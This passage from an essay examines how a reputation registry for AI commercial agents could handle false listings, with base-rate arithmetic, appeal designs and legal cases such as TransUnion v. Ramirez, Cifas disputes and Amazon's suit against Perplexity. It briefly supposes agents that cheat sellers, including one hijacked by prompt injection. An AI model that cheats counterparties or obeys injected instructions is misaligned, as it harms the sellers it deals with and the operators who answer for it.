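But a registry could reveal discounts even if it contained no prices. Many reputation systems show how many ratings a party has, so that readers can judge how reliable its score is. When the first hotel secretly cut its price to $180, its guests rose from 10 a night to 15. If every guest's agent left a rating, the other hotel could see the increase the next day and guess the reason.

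The registry could avoid this by updating the number of ratings only once a month. A discount that began just after an update would then stay hidden for about 30 nights, long enough to earn the hotel $2,000 more than it would lose in the price war that follows. Complaints could still appear immediately, because a report that a guest never paid doesn't reveal what any hotel charges.

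## What is owed to a counterparty that is wrongly listed?

If a complaint appears immediately, an honest seller can also start losing business immediately. Registries will wrongly list many honest parties because exploiters are rare. Suppose a registry covers a million counterparties, of whom 1,000 are exploiters, and uses a test that catches 99% of exploiters and wrongly flags 1% of honest parties. The test flags 990 exploiters and 9,990 honest parties, so 91% of the 10,980 parties on the list are honest.

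An agent that refused everyone on this list would usually turn away good business. If an honest swap is worth $20 to the operator, then under the earlier rule for refusals the agent should refuse a listed party only if a cheat would cost it more than about $202.

If the registry adds a second check that is independent of the first and just as accurate, and lists only parties that fail both, the list shrinks to 980 exploiters and 100 honest parties. About 91% of those listed are now exploiters, so an agent should refuse them even when being cheated would cost only $5.

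Independent checks are hard to find, though, because whatever makes an honest party look suspicious once will often do so again. *Locked out*, Lipson's investigation for the British consumer organisation Which?, quotes a lawyer on Nigerian clients who have trouble obtaining sterling and so move business funds through acquaintances. The money is legitimate, but the bank receiving it raises a false alarm, and another bank might well do the same. If half of the 9,990 honest parties failed the second check for the same reason as the first, about 5,045 would stay on the list and only 16% of the entries would be exploiters. Two agents that run on the same model could likewise make the same mistake in their complaints.

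Repeating a test also produces more errors. If the registry ran the first test every month and the test's mistakes were random, about 11% of honest parties would fail it at least once in a year.

### Everyone called Joe Smith

The American credit bureau TransUnion wrongly flagged many people by matching names alone. It offered lenders an alert when an applicant's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If the list contained a Joe Smith, TransUnion flagged every Joe Smith, according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2011, a California car dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit because of such an alert.

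Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with false alerts in their files. A jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned that award (*Los Angeles Times*, *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled*, 2021). By five votes to four, it held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm from the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not sue over them in federal court.

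A registry for agents might owe nothing in an American federal court for a false entry that nobody had looked up. But if operators used private lookups, neither the registry nor the listed party could tell whether anyone had seen the entry.

### Getting off a list

Ramirez's claim relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also lets people dispute errors without going to court. The credit bureau must investigate a dispute for free, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it can't verify. This helps people who can't prove that an entry is wrong. But the Act protects only individuals, so a booking company couldn't use it to dispute a wrongful registry listing.

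Merchants on Mastercard's MATCH list have fewer options. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), an acquirer must list a merchant within five days of deciding to drop it if the acquirer has "reason to believe" that one of the rules' conditions for listing exists. Mastercard can also list a merchant while investigating it, and deletes that entry if it clears the merchant. A listed merchant can ask to be removed without hiring a lawyer, but the answer, due within 30 days, comes from the same acquirer that listed it.

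A merchant that has fixed a card-security failure can get off the list early, but it needs a certificate from a Mastercard-approved examiner and a statement from its original acquirer, according to *How to Get Off the MATCH List*, a guide from the payments vendor Seamless Chex. A merchant that has reduced its excessive chargebacks generally has to wait out the five years.

People listed by Cifas, the UK fraud database, can take their complaint to an outside body. They first request their data from Cifas, then complain to the firm that filed the case. If they are unhappy with the firm's answer, Cifas will review the case, according to its *Complaints Form*. They can also go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman can't hear complaints against Cifas itself, but it can tell the firm to remove an entry and pay compensation.

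*Fraud markers* lists the evidence that the Financial Ombudsman Service expects from the firm, including call recordings, bank statements and an explanation of why the customer was not an innocent party. Asking for this evidence can settle the matter. In the Service's decision *DRN-4993723*, a lender had insisted that its entry was fair, but admitted a mistake when the ombudsman asked for its evidence.

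### How often do complaints succeed?

Lipson reports that the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints mentioning Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31% of such complaints. Cifas replied that the number of overturned cases was extremely low compared with the 409,000 its members had recorded in 2022. If the ombudsman upheld 31% of the 1,155 complaints, that would be about 358 cases, or 0.09% of the 409,000.

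The true error rate could be far from either figure. The 31% covers only people who found out about their entry and kept complaining, and the 0.09% is accurate only if everyone else was rightly listed. A firm doesn't have to tell people that it has reported them to Cifas, so many learn of it only after other firms turn them down.

Better figures are hard to get. In June 2025, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, refused a request for statistics on complaints about Cifas markers (*IC-390844-H7K1*, 2025). The Financial Ombudsman Service does publish figures for all the complaints it handles, and it resolved almost half of them within three months in 2025/26 (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*).

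Years can pass before someone complains about an entry. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6003168*, a man complained in August 2025 about an entry from 2022. The firm deleted it, apologised and offered him £150. Problems may continue even after deletion. In *DRN-5827642*, also from the Ombudsman, Cifas removed a man's six-year entry early after changing its rules on how long it keeps records. He still had difficulty opening accounts, and banks that did accept him kept reviewing his accounts.

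### When is a score a decision?

European law gives individuals some protection even when an entry is accurate. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, but the lender decides whether to grant it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether calculating this probability could itself be an automated decision.

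In the Schufa case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated individual decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. The credit agency, and not just the lender, must then comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, as Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court left the German court to decide whether the score had determined the loan refusal in this case and whether an exception applied, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to review the decision.

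A registry that only publishes scores could therefore count as making decisions under the law. If most agents automatically refuse anyone who scores below 0.5, telling operators they can ignore the score may not help the registry. Its position would be stronger if it let each operator set its own rule, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

The ruling wouldn't protect a company, and it probably wouldn't protect a person who lost a single $20 sale. But a sole trader whom nearly every agent refused to deal with could argue that the effect was significant.

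### Who pays for a false entry?

A company can sue for defamation or lost business, but it has to prove what the listing cost. The marketing company e360 sued the blocklist publisher Spamhaus for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus lost by default, so the courts never decided whether the listing was correct. After that, e360 only had to make a reasonable showing of its damages, as the Seventh Circuit explained in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

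The trial court first awarded e360 $11,715,000. An appeals court threw out that figure, and the trial court then awarded $27,002, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011). After a second appeal, e360 received $3. Balasubramani notes in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus* that a judge scolded e360's lawyer for bringing "a fly-by-night, nothing company" to court and claiming to have lost $130 million.

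Honest sellers could have the same difficulty, because most of their losses are sales that never happened. An agent that finds a seller on a list may move on to another seller without contacting the first. If the registry kept a log of lookups, that log would be the best evidence of the loss.

In 1985, the US Supreme Court upheld $350,000 in damages for a building firm after the credit-reporting company Dun & Bradstreet wrongly told five subscribers that the firm was bankrupt.

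People who report in good faith usually have a defence. American defamation law generally protects someone who passes on information to others with a legitimate shared interest in it, unless they know it is false or recklessly ignore the truth. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also blocks many defamation claims unless the false report was malicious. An operator that checked its records before reporting a loop of hotel swaps would probably have a good defence in the United States. Its defence would be weaker if it kept repeating the complaint after learning that the traveller had asked for the changes.

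Operators that only consult the registry face less risk. Businesses can usually choose whom to trade with, provided they don't discriminate unlawfully or agree with competitors on whom to refuse.

### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known recent dispute over a blocked AI agent concerns an entire product, the assistant that shops for users in Perplexity's Comet browser. Amazon had told Perplexity, an AI company, that its agents could not use Amazon's shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity launched Comet anyway and declined to label the assistant in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, and in March 2026 it won a temporary order barring the assistant.

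An appeals court cancelled the order on August 4. It held that when a user sends the assistant to Amazon, the user is the one who has "accessed" Amazon's computers (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court limited its ruling to the facts then before it (Retail Insight Network, *US court overturns Amazon injunction*). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners had lost some of their ability to set terms for AI agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

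The ruling makes it harder to treat an unwelcome shopping agent as a hacker, but it doesn't require a shop to serve one or to hear an appeal from one it blocks. The case also shows a problem for registries, which need agents to identify themselves even though this makes them easier to block. Without a fair way to correct mistakes, even honest operators would have a reason to keep their agents anonymous.

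### Whom should the entry name?

If a user's agent cheats a seller, the seller could report the agent, its operator, the model it runs on or the user. Each choice could harm different innocent people:

| Entry names | Suitable when | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It has a fault, or an attacker has taken it over | Its other users |
| The operator | It ordered the cheating or failed to stop it | Customers of its other agents |
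| The model | Hardly ever | Every operator that uses the model |
| The user | The user gave the agent dishonest instructions | Anyone the registry confuses with the user |

Naming the model in a blacklist entry would be like blocking an internet address that thousands of websites share. If 1,000 operators use a model and one of them cheats, the entry would be wrong about the other 999. Anyone who finds a flaw in the model itself should report it to the developer.

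An entry that names only the agent does the least harm to others, but a dishonest operator can easily replace the agent. The registry should therefore list the agent first and add the operator or user only if there is evidence that they were responsible. The Financial Ombudsman Service applies a similar test to people whose bank accounts receive stolen money. In *DRN-5813514*, it decided that Monzo, a British bank, should not have listed a 17-year-old because the evidence didn't show that he had knowingly received the funds. If a prompt injection made an agent cheat, its operator may be just as innocent. Other agents still need to avoid the compromised agent, but the registry should list it as compromised and end the listing once the operator has fixed it.

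Identity theft can also lead to a wrongful listing. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5946650* concerns a man whom the bank Santander reported because his details matched those in fraudulent loan applications elsewhere, although his own application was genuine. A registry could make the same mistake if an exploiter posed as an honest hotel.

Anyone whose trade is blocked by an entry should be able to challenge it, including users and companies that the entry might not name. Agents have no legal rights of their own, but they could file appeals for their operators.

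### Can an appeal keep up with automatic refusals?

Suppose an honest booking firm makes 100 sales a day to agents and earns $5 on each. A false entry that makes all those agents refuse to buy would cost the firm $500 a day, or $15,000 over a 30-day wait for an answer.

Software can handle the first steps. Each refusal could include the registry's name, the entry's number and a code for the alleged misconduct, so that the listed firm's software could appeal within seconds. The registry could immediately correct simple errors, such as confusing the firm with another that has a similar name. In more complicated cases, the operator that complained would have three days to show an arbitrator its sealed evidence, or the entry would lapse.

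Appeals could still overwhelm the arbitrators. If all 10,980 parties on the first list appealed and each case took half an hour, one person would need nearly three years to hear them. The second check would cut the list to 1,080 parties and the hearings to about 14 weeks. Checking properly before listing anyone therefore takes much less work than relying on appeals.

Whether agents should keep refusing a seller while its appeal is pending depends on how many of the listed sellers are honest. Suppose an exploiter would also take $500 a day. With the first list, where 91% of entries are honest, suspending an entry would save honest sellers an average of $455 a day and let exploiters take $45. With the second list, the figures are almost exactly reversed. But these averages make suspension look better than it is, because exploiters would have a strong incentive to appeal, while some honest sellers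 wouldn't bother.

A deposit could make it safer to suspend a listing during an appeal. A seller that wanted to keep trading during a three-day appeal would put up $1,500, the most an exploiter would take in that time, and the registry would use the money to repay victims if the appeal failed. At 5% interest, tying up the deposit would cost an honest seller about 62 cents. Agents would also have to limit what they spent with the seller, or an exploiter could steal much more than the deposit during the three days. Sellers without $1,500 would need another option, such as accepting payment only after the guest has checked in.

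### Would notice warn the exploiters?

People can't appeal against an entry they don't know about. Telling them they are listed also gives exploiters an early warning to change names, but the busiest exploiters learn less from it than honest parties do. An exploiter that runs 100 laps a day completes about four an hour, so it will soon notice that agents have stopped accepting its offers. A small hotel that sells one room a week to an agent might take months to notice.

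Secrecy is more useful before the refusals begin. If the registry warned every suspect it was investigating, exploiters could change names before it finished, or learn to avoid its decoy agents. The registry could keep an investigation secret as long as agents didn't refuse the suspect because of the investigation.

Once a listing takes effect, the notice should describe the alleged misconduct and roughly when it happened, but not how the registry detected it. An honest seller may need more detail to defend itself, which the arbitrator could provide case by case.

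### Expiry and compensation

Long listings can punish mainly honest parties, because exploiters abandon their names. Suppose 90% of the 980 exploiters on the second list return under new names within a week, while the 100 honest firms keep theirs. Only 98 exploiters still use a listed name, so about half of the parties that agents now refuse are honest, and on the first list 99% would be honest.

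If a listed agent can easily get a new name, a five-year listing protects other agents little better than a short one. Longer listings make more sense when new names are hard to get or the registry has verified the owner's identity. An entry based on one unchecked complaint could expire after a few days, while one that an arbitrator has confirmed could last for years.

Requiring a registry to compensate honest parties that it wrongly lists would push it to add the second test. Suppose it pays each of them $1,000, equal to two days' losses for the booking firm, and each correct listing prevents an exploiter from taking another $250. With only the first test, the registry would pay almost $10 million in compensation to prevent about $250,000 in losses. Adding the second test would reduce compensation to about $100,000 while still preventing $245,000 in losses.

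Compensation could come from a fund supported by membership fees. If 1,000 operators split $100,000, each would pay $100. An operator that knowingly filed a false complaint should have to repay the fund, but if honest operators had to pay $1,000 for every mistake, few would report a $5 loss.
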